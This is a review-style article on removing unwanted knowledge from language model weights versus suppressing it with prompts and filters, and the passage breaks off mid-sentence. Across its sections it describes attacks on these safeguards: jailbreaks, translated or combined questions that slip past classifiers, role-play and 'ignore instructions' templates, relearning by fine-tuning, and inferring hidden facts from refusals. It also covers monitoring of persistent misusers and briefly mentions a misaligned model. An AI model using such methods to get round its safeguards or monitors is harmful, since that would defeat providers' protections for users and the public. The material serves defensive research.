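# When Suppressing a Language Model's Knowledge at Inference Time Is Enough, and When It Must Leave the Weights

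## Suppressing knowledge, removing it, and who can reach the model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. Developers train the model by running it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting the weights in small steps to make the token that actually came next more probable. That text includes material a developer would rather the model not repeat to users, such as private addresses, long passages from copyrighted novels, or laboratory methods that would help someone make a weapon.

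A developer who finds such material in a finished model can suppress it at inference time (when the model is run after training) or remove it from the weights. Suppression leaves the weights unchanged and uses prompts and filters to stop the model from revealing the material. Removal means either altering the trained model or training another that never had the material. Changing the weights costs more and can damage the rest of the model, and researchers disagree about whether current methods remove anything at all. The choice depends largely on who can reach the model and how. It also depends on the developer's purpose, since a law may set requirements for stored data that have little to do with whether anyone ever reads it in an answer.

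### How weights hold a fact

If a private person's street address appeared on a few web pages in the training text, the trained model may complete her name and the words "lives at" with the right street and number. Training slightly shifted a great many weights, which together make those tokens probable after her name, so nobody could point to one place in the weights that holds the address. The same weights also help the model continue other names, other addresses, and sentences about the weather. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes facts in a model as entangled with one another and shared across contexts, so that an edit aimed at one fact can disturb unrelated knowledge.

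Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody has a clean way to find a single training example in a model's parameters and delete it, as one can delete a database row without changing the rows around it. They also distinguish two kinds of information a developer might want to remove. An address printed on a training page is observed information, and engineers can search the training text for it. General knowledge of how to synthesize a toxic molecule is latent information, which the model may have assembled from thousands of documents, none of which contains the whole. Because no list of documents corresponds to that knowledge, even a developer with perfect records would have trouble saying what to delete.

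A model can also encode facts in its parameters that it does not express in its outputs, which *Inside-Out* (2025) calls "hidden knowledge". In the paper's most extreme cases, an internal measure showed perfect knowledge of the correct answer, yet the model almost never generated it, even over a very large number of attempts. A model's failure to output an address is therefore weak evidence that the address is absent from the weights.

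### The chain around a served model

Most users never touch the model itself. They type into a chat window, or their software sends requests to an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers pass each request through several stages. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw this arrangement as a sequence in which one component can block, rewrite or reroute the request, the model generates a response, and another component can filter or redact that response before the user receives it. Reduced to essentials, the chain has four links:

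- The system prompt is text that the developer writes and the server adds to every user's request. It might tell the model never to give out private persons' addresses. Bogen and colleagues call such instructions generally imprecise.
- The input filter checks the request before the model receives it. It may be a simple list of forbidden terms or a classifier, which is a separate model trained to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable.
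- The model computes a response from the system prompt and the request.
- The output filter checks that response and can withhold it or strike out part of it.

Developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Of these four safeguards, only safety training is in the language model's own weights. Developers can change the other three without retraining the model, although a filter that is itself a classifier may need some retraining.

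### Where each safeguard acts

The earliest method is pretraining data filtering, in which developers search the training text for unwanted material and leave it out before the main training run, so that the model never learns it. The usual tools are keyword filters and classifiers that look for content such as weapons development, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposed this filtering as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download. The search must find nearly every relevant document. Even then, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, a model can sometimes infer the missing material from the harmless texts that remain.

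Refusal training comes after the model has learned to continue text. Developers collect requests the model should decline, pair them with polite refusals, and train the model further until a refusal is the likely response. This training changes the weights and how the model responds to those requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in place.

Post-hoc unlearning also works on a trained model, but it targets the knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set of material the model should no longer show knowledge of, and a retain set of material it should still handle well. An algorithm then alters the weights to worsen performance on the forget set while keeping performance on the retain set steady. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum classed this method as exploratory and reported that developers relied more heavily on measures they apply after deployment, such as prompts and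 filters that act on each request.

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts unlearning methods by what they are intended to achieve, which sorting safeguards by stage leaves open. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set. Suppression-intended methods are meant only to make the model behave as if it lacked that knowledge, which it may still encode.

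The standard removal-intended method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is small when the model gives the training text a high probability. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set, so that each step makes the unwanted text less probable. Left alone, it soon wrecks the model, so developers usually minimize a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

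Here L_forget is the reversed loss on the forget set, L_retain penalizes any drop in quality on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. A variant called negative preference optimization compares the model with its earlier state, so the model moves toward collapse far more slowly.

Methods intended to suppress knowledge are more varied, and many of them also change the weights. One trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. Representation misdirection, or RMU, retrains some of the model's layers so that forget-set text produces internal activations close to a fixed random vector, while activations on the retain set stay near their original values. Others leave the weights alone and add examples or confidentiality instructions to the prompt. Inference-time prompts and filters are therefore only some of the suppression methods, and a developer who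 reports having "changed the weights" may not have aimed to remove the knowledge.

A method intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it. Ren and colleagues conclude that this is mostly what happens with gradient ascent. Part of their evidence comes from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Researchers compared a model's internal representations of questions it had unlearned, questions it had retained, and similar questions it had never seen. If the model had lost the unlearned knowledge, it ought to treat those questions like the never-seen ones. Instead, the never-seen questions stayed close to the retained ones, and the unlearned questions moved far away from both. When the researchers put an unlearned question and an ordinary one into the same prompt, the answer to the ordinary one also got worse. Ren and colleagues infer that the model still recognizes the unlearned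 questions and has learned to fail whenever they appear.

### The reference model, and what counts as removal

The usual standard for judging unlearning is a model retrained from scratch on the training text without the forget set. The deleted examples cannot have shaped this model's weights. Researchers call this the gold standard, and Ren and colleagues build their definition of unlearning on it. The task is to minimize the distance D(p_u, p*) between the unlearned model's output probabilities, p_u, and the retrained model's, p*.

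Exact unlearning must produce models with the same probability distribution as retraining without the deleted data. One such scheme, SISA, splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate copies of the model, so that a deletion requires redoing only some of the training. Shankar and colleagues judge its overhead prohibitive for large language models. Approximate unlearning has far less overhead but allows a bounded difference from the retrained model. The bound is proved mathematically under certain assumptions, and Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all such proofs concern older kinds of models that sort inputs into fixed categories.

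Retraining also guarantees less than its nickname suggests, because a model can still produce information that was left out of its training data. A model retrained without a particular phone number can still produce that number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues give a more striking example in CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licenses. Some of these were personal photographs that included Mickey Mouse, and the model generates recognizable pictures of him. Comparison with a retrained model measures the influence of a defined set of examples, but it doesn't show whether the right examples were included in that set.

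A second difficulty is that p in the definition refers to outputs. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that two models can give the same outputs while only one still encodes the capability, and that in its experiments this model recovered the capability quickly under further training. By a stricter standard, knowledge has been removed when restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Relearning is the recovery of suppressed or unlearned knowledge by a small amount of further training. Tamper resistance is how much further training or editing a safeguard withstands before it fails.

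In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define tamper resistance against further training as the number of training updates a fixed attack method needs to bring the model's expected loss, on a dataset that represents the target behavior, down to a chosen level. They show that removing all the information does not guarantee a high number. In their example, the weights of a model's last layer are all zero, so the model gives the same output for every input and no decoding method can extract the right answers from it. Yet the features that feed the last layer are intact, and in a special case a single update restores the behavior. Even if restoring a behavior takes "about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it," both may take few updates.

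Someone who can train the model on a removed address already has it, so relearning a single address matters only if training on something else, such as other people's addresses, brings it back. Ren and colleagues review studies that recovered unlearned material by training on related but harmless text. Relearning is a broader concern for skills, because someone who has a few textbook pages might still want a model that can apply them.

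### A test for "enough"

"Enough" needs a definition that applies to filters and altered weights alike. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, wrote one for attackers who hold a model's weights, and it extends readily to other kinds of access. Let M be the original system and S the same system with its safeguard. Let A(B) be the set of all attacks that a given kind of access permits within a budget B of time, money and computing power. The safeguard suffices if two conditions hold:

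max Leak(a(S)) ≤ τ, taken over every attack a in A(B)

Ability(M) − Ability(S) ≤ ε

The first line limits leakage. It takes the maximum over attacks because an attacker needs only one that works. Proud and Fram also take the maximum over ways of asking, because they found models that refuse a direct question but still pick the true answer from a list of candidates. The second line limits the damage to everything else, since otherwise a model that outputs nothing would pass.

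The attacker's budget has to be finite because, as Proud and Fram observe, an attacker with enough computing power can train a model from scratch, regardless of any changes to somebody else's weights. Their practical aim is to make recovery require substantial resources. Strong attacks can also exaggerate leakage. Ren and colleagues cite work showing that soft-token attacks, which tune the numerical form of the prompt until the model produces a chosen text, can extract "knowledge" from models that were never trained on it. A fair measurement subtracts whatever the same attack extracts from the reference model.

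The values of τ and ε are matters of judgment, and they will differ between a home address and a method for making a pathogen more lethal. Some demands do not fit the test. Bogen and colleagues mention a person who objects that a company used her data without consent. Her deletion request may have nothing to do with outputs, and a leakage score of zero would not satisfy it.

### Five kinds of access

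The remaining term is the set A(B), which depends on access. A threat model is a description of who might try to extract the knowledge, what access they have and how much effort they can spend. Five kinds of access cover most cases.

| Access | What the person can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Closed API | Send requests and read what the servers return | Every link of the chain, and the account |
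| Fine-tuning API | Also upload examples on which the servers train a private copy of the model, without seeing its weights | The training service and the servers that run the copy |
| Staff access | Depending on the job, query the bare model, read filter lists and logs, or handle training data and weights | Internal permissions and records of use |
| Stolen weights | Run, study and retrain the model in secret on other machines | Nothing in the thief's copy |
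| Open weights | Download, run, change and pass on the model, as anyone else may | The choice of what to publish, until the day of publication |

Security researchers often use a coarser scale. In the version Shankar and colleagues adopt, a black-box attacker can only send queries, a gray-box attacker also knows something about the model's construction or the unlearning procedure, and a white-box attacker has the weights and can inspect every step of the calculation. A closed API ordinarily gives black-box access, while stolen or open weights give white-box access. Customers of a fine-tuning API do not fit the scale well, because they can change the weights but cannot see them.

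The private person's address shows how much of the chain each of these people encounters. Suppose she complains and the developer responds with suppression alone. Engineers add a line about private addresses to the system prompt, set the input filter to catch questions about where she lives, and enter her street and number in a list that the output filter compares with every response. The address is now in the archived training text, the weights and the filter's list. As Bogen and colleagues point out, filtering can awkwardly require an operator to keep the information it wants to withhold.

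A stranger who asks the chat service where she lives meets all four links. The input filter may stop the question. If the stranger finds a wording that passes, the model receives it along with the system prompt, and the output filter checks the response before the stranger sees it. The stranger can try again in another language, or ask for the street one letter at a time, as long as the developer leaves the account open.

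When a customer uses the fine-tuning service, the developer can also screen the uploaded examples before training on them. Training then changes the weights of the customer's copy, including any refusal training they contain. The copy still runs on the developer's servers, so its requests and responses can pass through the same two filters if the developer has kept them in place for customized models.

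Inside the company, access depends on a person's job. An engineer who tests new models may query the model without input or output filters. A colleague who maintains the output filter can read the address in the list, and another who manages the training text can search for it there, so neither needs to extract it from the weights. Someone in sales may use the model through exactly the same chain as a customer.

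A thief who copies the weights file does not get the system prompt or the filters, which are separate text and software on the developer's servers. Refusal training and post-hoc unlearning change the weights, so the thief would get their effects too, but in this example the developer has used neither to protect the address. The thief can prompt the model, examine its activations or train it further, with no one monitoring the requests.

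Someone who downloads openly released weights can also run the model without the developer's safeguards, but here the developer has consented and anyone can get a copy. The developer may publish a recommended system prompt and a filter with the weights, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that users of open weights can modify or bypass any part of the system. The developer could not release this particular filter anyway, because its list contains the address.

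## The case that suppression is enough behind an API

Someone who asks a chat service where a private person lives cannot look inside the model. If no request ever brings back the address, that user is no better off than if the weights had never held it. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University argued that changing the outputs can be enough where users reach a model only through an API. They compared prompts and filters, which they call guardrails, with methods that retrain the weights. They did not present guardrails as a universal solution, and they accepted that guardrails fail any definition of unlearning that requires the weights to match a retrained model's.

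### Why only outputs would matter

A little notation makes the reasoning exact. Let P_S(y | x) be the probability that the suppressed system returns response y to request x, where x includes any earlier conversation. Let P_R(y | x) be the same probability for a model retrained without the address. Suppose that

P_S(y | x) = P_R(y | x) for every request x.

A user can now send any number of requests and choose each one after reading the previous responses. The probability of any series of responses is a product of such terms, one for each request, and each term is equal for the two systems. The products are therefore equal too, so no one can tell from the transcript which system produced it. Thaker and colleagues make the point informally when they say that guardrails and fine-tuning (further training of the finished model) could equally well produce outputs that protect the data.

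They also wrote that nobody had conclusively shown that fine-tuning makes knowledge harder to recover than a prompt or a filter does. This was their reply to researchers who regard fine-tuning as the only "true" unlearning. Later evidence that gradient ascent mostly suppresses knowledge has strengthened their argument.

Requiring the two systems to match on every request is a demanding standard for a filter. Thaker and colleagues set a weaker one by assuming an "honest but curious" user, who asks ordinary questions about the withheld material. This user does not design requests to defeat the safeguard or adjust her questions in light of earlier answers, and she has no earlier version of the model for comparison. The two systems then need to match only on ordinary questions. In their review, Ren and colleagues similarly accept suppression for many commercial services, as long as the model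 no longer reproduces the material "under expected usage conditions".

Even an honest user may notice suppression, because a model that never learned a fact is more likely to make something up than to refuse to discuss it. Thaker and colleagues concede that their filters would fail a statistical comparison with a retrained model, but argue that an API user has no retrained model to compare. But a refusal can be informative without that comparison. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, describe a clinical assistant trained not to connect a certain patient with HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses only when a question pairs the two, a user can infer the connection from the refusal. In their experiments, an automated search for unusual refusals identified the hidden names with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the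 forgotten questions. The search used only text responses and some questions known to be outside the forget set.

The models in that experiment had altered weights and no external filter, so the problem is not limited to filters. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* also reports that unlearning leaves traces in a model's responses, even to questions unrelated to the forgotten material. A developer could avoid telltale refusals by having the service invent a plausible answer, but that would misinform people. Thaker and colleagues consider it an advantage of prompts that they produce refusals more reliably than fine-tuning, which tended to produce fabrications.

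### Weights that are already public

The second argument is that unlearning comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone may have kept a copy, and unlearning in a later version does not change that copy. Thaker and colleagues conclude that, for privacy, unlearning is only meaningful for models whose weights stay private and whose users see only outputs. If only outputs matter for those users, then changing the weights is useful mainly for models that someone may later publish or steal. This follows from their two arguments, though Thaker and colleagues do not say it.

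Later unlearning can even make an earlier release more revealing. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, studied an attacker who has a model from before a deletion and another that the developer retrained without the deleted text. The two differ most where that text made a difference, so the attacker can exaggerate the difference to guess the next token:

log q = log p_after + w · (log p_before − log p_after), with w greater than 1

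Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the two models give a token, and q is the attacker's estimate of that token's probability in the deleted text. The researchers supplied the first half of each deleted passage and counted exact completions of the rest. On one benchmark, the pre-deletion version of Phi-1.5, a small model, completed 10.1% of passages, and the two versions combined completed 22.4%. For Llama-2-7B, a larger model that had memorized more, the figure rose from 38.4% to 43.8%. The retraining was exact, so a better unlearning algorithm would not have helped.

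This attack requires either both sets of weights or saved token probabilities from both versions, and an API that returns only text provides neither. The attack applies most directly to a developer who publishes a model, receives a complaint and then publishes a corrected version.

The argument from earlier release is weaker for dangerous knowledge than for private data. Thaker and colleagues note in a footnote that companies building on a model have reasons to adopt a safer version, including their own liability, so an old release matters less for dangerous knowledge. The argument also doesn't extend to the next model, which may know much more.

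### Harry Potter, invented authors and weapons questions

Thaker and colleagues tested guardrails on three benchmarks that other researchers had designed for fine-tuning methods. The first, "Who's Harry Potter?", has 300 questions about the novels, and GPT-4 scores each response from 0 to 5 for familiarity with them. The guardrail was a short instruction to answer as if the model were unfamiliar with the books. It halved the score of Llama-2-7B, but the score was still higher than that of a copy fine-tuned for 20 steps. With the same instruction, the larger Llama-2-13B did better than that fine-tuned copy, and GPT-4 did better than every Llama model in the test, largely by refusing to answer. Comparing a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one is not quite fair, as the researchers acknowledge, but the trend suggests that prompting works better as models improve at following instructions.

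The instruction also lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning unrelated to the novels, from 57.7% to 18.9%. Fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.7%.

On the TOFU benchmark, a prompt telling the model to forget did not change its responses at all. The model was Llama-2-7B, trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and the task is to suppress what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of those authors. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, offers a likely reason the prompt failed. Asking a model to feign ignorance works best for famous subjects, because the model has to know a subject well to pretend not to know it. For an obscure person's address, the instruction would also have to describe the secret, and the model might then repeat it.

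Thaker and colleagues used output filters instead. One gave a second model each response and the list of forgotten authors, and asked whether the response contained information about any of them. Another was a small classifier trained on top of Llama-2-7B. The simplest searched the response for the authors' names. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of forget-set questions on which the system abstained, followed by the percentage of retain-set questions it still answered correctly.

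| Output filter | 1% of authors | 5% of authors | 10% of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 95.0 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained classifier | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| Name search | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

GPT-4 withheld between 92% and 97.5% of what it should have and almost nothing else. With the same kind of prompt, Llama-2-7B blocked most legitimate answers once the list of names grew, but a little training largely fixed this. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same group, points out that every TOFU item contains an author's full name in either the question or the answer. A filter that searched both for names caught at least 99.7% of the forget set in all three versions. Real questions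 about real people rarely include full names so reliably, so the filter's success on TOFU may not carry over to them.

The third benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. An output filter is useless here because the response is a single letter. Thaker and colleagues therefore filtered the questions, using Llama-2-7B to decide whether each would suit an ordinary college exam. If it would not, the system told the answering model to give a random wrong answer. This lowered accuracy in biology from 63.7% to 47.5%. Simply instructing the model to answer weapons questions incorrectly lowered it to 48.7%, and RMU, which alters the weights, lowered it to 31.2%. In chemistry, the filter lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3%, while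 RMU left it unchanged.

The filter did less damage to harmless knowledge than RMU. On college-level virology questions, which the model was supposed to keep answering, accuracy was 52.4% before any safeguard, 48.2% with the filter and 25.9% after RMU. But the filter did not suppress very much, since it left the model's score on biological weapons questions nearly halfway between its original level and guessing. Thaker and colleagues thought the prompt was useful mainly as a quick check on the benchmark.

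### Deletion requests that keep arriving

In the TOFU table, the weaker filter got worse as its list of names grew, and a real service would keep receiving new deletion requests. Pan and Wang (2026) tested this case in *ICCU* by re-creating two of the guardrails from Thaker and colleagues and requiring each to enforce every request received so far.

The prompted filter did badly. Llama-3-8B, given one list of all the authors to forget, refused 67.5% of questions about the first group and about half of those about the two larger groups. It also refused between 15% and 18% of questions it should have allowed. Llama-2-7B caught less than a quarter of the forget-set questions in every group. Pan and Wang used much smaller models than GPT-4 and filtered questions, whereas the original test filtered responses, so their figures do not contradict the GPT-4 results. They do show that a prompted filter's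 accuracy depends on how well the model can check a list.

Pan and Wang's own system, ICCU, avoids the long list. It groups the examples in each deletion request by meaning, and a language model writes a short refusal rule for each group. The developer can then discard the examples and keep the rules, along with a numerical summary of each group. When a new question arrives, ICCU first does a fast comparison with those summaries. If the question is far from all of them, the main model answers as usual. Otherwise, a language model reads the three nearest rules and decides whether any applies.

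With Llama-3-8B, this system refused between 92.5% and 97.5% of forget-set questions on TOFU and wrongly refused at most 7.5% of the others. In a longer trial, the researchers added 20 requests one after another, each covering five authors. The refusal rate for an earlier request never changed by more than two percentage points as later ones arrived, and wrongful refusals stayed between 2% and 5%.

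In the same study, Pan and Wang compared suppression with repeated changes to the weights. They applied the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry parts of WMDP to Qwen3-14B in turn, then measured its general knowledge on MMLU, a broad academic test.

| Method | Biology questions in WMDP (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| ICCU as a filter | 27.1% | 73.1% |
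| RMU | 46.1% | 59.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.5% | 23.9% |

Gradient ascent suppressed the model's knowledge of biology by making it guess on everything. ICCU scored near 25% partly because, in these tests, it substituted a random answer whenever a rule applied. But its small loss on MMLU is an advantage, and for a provider that must process deletions every month, it is the best evidence for suppression.

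### Cost, speed and control

A provider can add a rule of this kind without any training and cancel it by deleting it. If a court reverses an order or a complaint turns out to be mistaken, the provider doesn't have to teach the model the material again. The rules are also in plain English, so a reviewer can read what the service refuses. Pan and Wang's system can activate any subset of its rules, so a provider could in principle block detailed virology for the public and allow it for a vetted laboratory. Doing this by changing the weights would require at least two versions of the model.

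Unlike altered weights, filters add processing time to each query. In Pan and Wang's tests, the check took about 45 milliseconds on average for general questions and 146 for biology questions from WMDP, most of which needed the second stage. Liu still ranks content filters as cheaper and unlearning as more adaptable. His intuition in May 2024 was that fine-tuning steered models better than prompting and was harder to attack, but he called this very much up for debate.

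A firm that builds a product on another company's model usually reaches it through an API, and *CBD* (2026) notes that such a firm can't use methods that edit the weights. If the API returns only finished text, the firm also can't adjust the model's token probabilities from outside. It can still rewrite requests and screen responses, but it should describe these measures accurately. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) advises against calling them removal from the model without evidence that attempts to recover the material fail.

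### Knowledge that comes back through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that a service would need filters even if unlearning worked perfectly, because a language model can use information that first appears in a request. They call the return of removed knowledge by this route "ununlearning".

In their example, a model knows what cats and stripes are and what "big" means. The developer deletes everything it knows about tigers. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete the concept of stripes, and the model would no longer understand zebras. A similar problem arises with explosives, because a model that can help with chemistry schoolwork keeps many of the facts from which someone could work out a forbidden recipe. Exact retraining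 does not help, since the retrained model also knows those facts. The developer must therefore keep watching for requests that combine them.

Shumailov and colleagues present this as a conceptual argument and did not test how often it succeeds. They limit it to dangerous or otherwise forbidden content and leave privacy aside. The user still has to describe what is missing, which someone who doesn't know it may be unable to do, so removal could stop a novice but only delay an expert.

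The argument shows that filters are necessary, but not that they are enough. If every service must run a filter, changing the weights is useful only for what the filter misses. Shumailov and colleagues expect filters to miss some harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful can depend on context that the filter does not have.

### A user who adapts

The proof from identical outputs covers every possible user, even an adversarial one, but only if the two systems match on every possible request. Thaker and colleagues measured filters on fixed lists of ordinary questions. A filter can score a high average on such a list and still fail completely on a wording the list omits. They state that their threat model excludes users who search for such wordings, and they cite work by others on inputs designed to get past guard models.

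Simple changes to a question can get it past a classifier. Thaker, Hu and colleagues joined two questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author, and sent them as a single request. A method that relies on a classifier to recognize forget-set questions treated the pair as an ordinary request, and the model answered both. Pan and Wang reused the trained classifier from the 2024 paper and tested it on translated TOFU questions. It had caught every forget-set question in English, but it caught only 11% to 20% in Russian and 10% or less in Chinese.

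ICCU worked far better on translated questions, catching more than 90% of prohibited ones in every language tested, although in Chinese it also refused around 30% of permitted questions. It also withstood two well-known tricks, in which the attacker tells the model to play a character without rules or to ignore its instructions. But both tricks used fixed templates, and Pan and Wang did not test an attacker who reads each refusal and revises the next attempt.

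A rough calculation shows why persistence matters. Suppose a filter stops 97.5% of attempts, GPT-4's best result on TOFU, and that each new wording has an independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.975ⁿ

which is about 22% for ten attempts and 92% for a hundred. Independence is only an assumption. A filter might catch every version of one question and no version of another, in which case repetition alone would achieve little. On the other hand, an attacker who learns from each response should do better than one who rewords at random. A provider can limit the number of attempts by closing suspicious accounts, and tests of deployed filters give a better idea of how many it takes in practice.

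Altering the weights with current methods does not prove that users can't get at the knowledge either. Ren and colleagues describe an attack that recovered 54% of supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding optimized strings to the prompt, without access to the weights. *ST²U* (2026) found that knowledge suppressed by examples in the prompt remained highly recoverable through text queries, and that knowledge targeted by RMU also became easier to recover when the attacker opened with harmless conversation or sampled many responses. Behind an API, suppression is still often better than existing unlearning methods, but it keeps the knowledge only from users who don't try very hard. When a filter misses a request, the unchanged model behind it can give the full answer.

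## The case for taking knowledge out of the weights even in closed models

Removing knowledge from the weights could give a provider a second safeguard behind its filters. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced the weapons questions, that companies with closed models are well placed to do this because they can alter the weights before anyone uses the model. A user might then jailbreak the model, using a prompt that overcomes its training to refuse, and still get no help with a weapon because the model no longer has the knowledge.

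How much this second obstacle adds depends on how it fails. Let f be the probability that a new wording gets past the filter, and r the probability that the model then gives the correct answer. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − f · r)ⁿ

The earlier calculation for a filter alone used an f of 2.5%. With the same f and unchanged weights, r is close to 1, and the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is still about 92%. If altered weights reduce r to 10%, that chance falls to 22%. If the model has truly lost the knowledge, r is only the chance of a lucky guess, and repeated attempts achieve little. The 22% figure assumes that the filter and the altered weights fail independently. A role-playing story that gets past the filter may also get around the altered weights, which would make r much higher for the requests that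 reach the model.

A provider can also try to catch persistent users. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives an example in which a would-be bioterrorist needs 100 answers and automated monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each request. The provider then has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, chance of catching the user in time. The chance falls to 40% if ten answers are enough and 5% if one is, so monitoring is much better at stopping a long project than at protecting a single fact. Redwood Research doubts that a few good answers would help a bioterrorist much, but acknowledges that its argument may depend on this.

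The first step in Redwood Research's plan is to leave biology data, especially virology, out of the general model's training text. Customers who need biology would use a second model, trained further on the omitted material. To get access, they would submit something like a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price. The plan has no separate model for hacking, because Redwood Research expects the main model will have to be capable of cybercrime.

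### Students and hackers on the same service

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, made the general argument for removal in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). If a model has memorized facts that would help someone build a biological weapon, removing those facts ends that risk, while a safeguard that only blocks access to them works until somebody finds a new jailbreak. Roger also wants removal to limit what a misaligned model could do.

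A commenter on the post objected that misuse sounded more like a security and authentication problem. Roger replied that a public service can almost never tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, and that insiders may also misuse models. Companies therefore rely on refusals and account monitoring, which Roger considers far from foolproof.

Uncertainty about users is also a problem for removal. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that unlearning takes a concept away from everyone, whatever their reasons for asking. Roger concedes this for skills that a provider wants to keep. A model that helps students with hacking exercises has the knowledge a criminal needs, and removing it cannot block one use without blocking the other. Removal is therefore an option only for knowledge that a provider is willing to deny to every user of a given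 model.

Li and colleagues suggested serving the unlearned model to everyday users and the original to approved ones, such as security professionals and virologists. Their benchmark covers chemistry, but they left chemical knowledge in the models because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

Stephen Casper argued in *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* (2023) that a model in a high-stakes setting should know only what its intended application requires. Developers cannot foresee every failure, and a model without unnecessary abilities has fewer ways to fail. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) applies this idea by training the model to forget everything except what the developer chooses to retain, so nobody has to list every harmful expression in advance. This should suit a tutoring product better than a general assistant, which would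 need an enormous list of things to keep.

### Access that widens later

The proof that suppression can be enough compares two systems by the responses they return to users. But a closed model may not stay closed. Somebody may leak it, or the company may open a fine-tuning service or publish the weights once it has a newer product. If the weights leave the company, whoever has them can run the model without the company's prompts and filters.

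*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) shows mathematically that testing a model's outputs cannot establish how much further training would improve its performance on forbidden material. It constructs two models with identical outputs on both the forbidden material and the material to retain, but one step of further training improves their performance on the forbidden material by different amounts. Today's users could not detect this difference, but someone who later gained the ability to train the models could.

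Attacks can also improve while access stays the same. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites researchers who raised a model's score on a cybersecurity test up to 20-fold by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. Developers can therefore release a model with adequate safeguards and later discover that it is more capable than they thought. DeepMind recommends measuring dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off.

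Unlearning has to meet a higher standard if it is meant to protect against wider access than if it is meant to make up for imperfect filters. Wider access may include training, so the knowledge must really be gone.

### Retraining on part of what the model forgot

Li and colleagues initially had encouraging evidence. Their method, CUT, a forerunner of RMU, pushed a model's activations on hazardous text toward those of a novice. It lowered Yi-34B's accuracy on biological weapons questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to guessing, while general knowledge on MMLU fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. Simple classifiers trained to read the correct answers from the altered model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the altered one after 2,500.

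That search covered one prompt on biology and one on cybersecurity. Nathaniel Li, the paper's first author, and a partly different team later used handwritten jailbreaks to extract hazardous information from RMU models that had resisted many automated attacks. Nobody can try every jailbreak, so a model that resists every one tested may still contain the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, looked for a test that doesn't depend on guessing the right prompt. They began with a definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

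I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, and the training text had said so, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They assembled sets of 785 facts, chosen so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the others, and divided each set into five groups of 157. One set contained the years of major twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all 785 facts in Llama 3 8B. Then they retrained the model on four of the groups, written as multiple-choice questions with the correct answers, and tested it on the fifth.

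The 628 facts don't contain the answers to the other 157. If those answers come back, they must have been in the weights all along, and the retraining only restored the model's tendency to give them. The measure is

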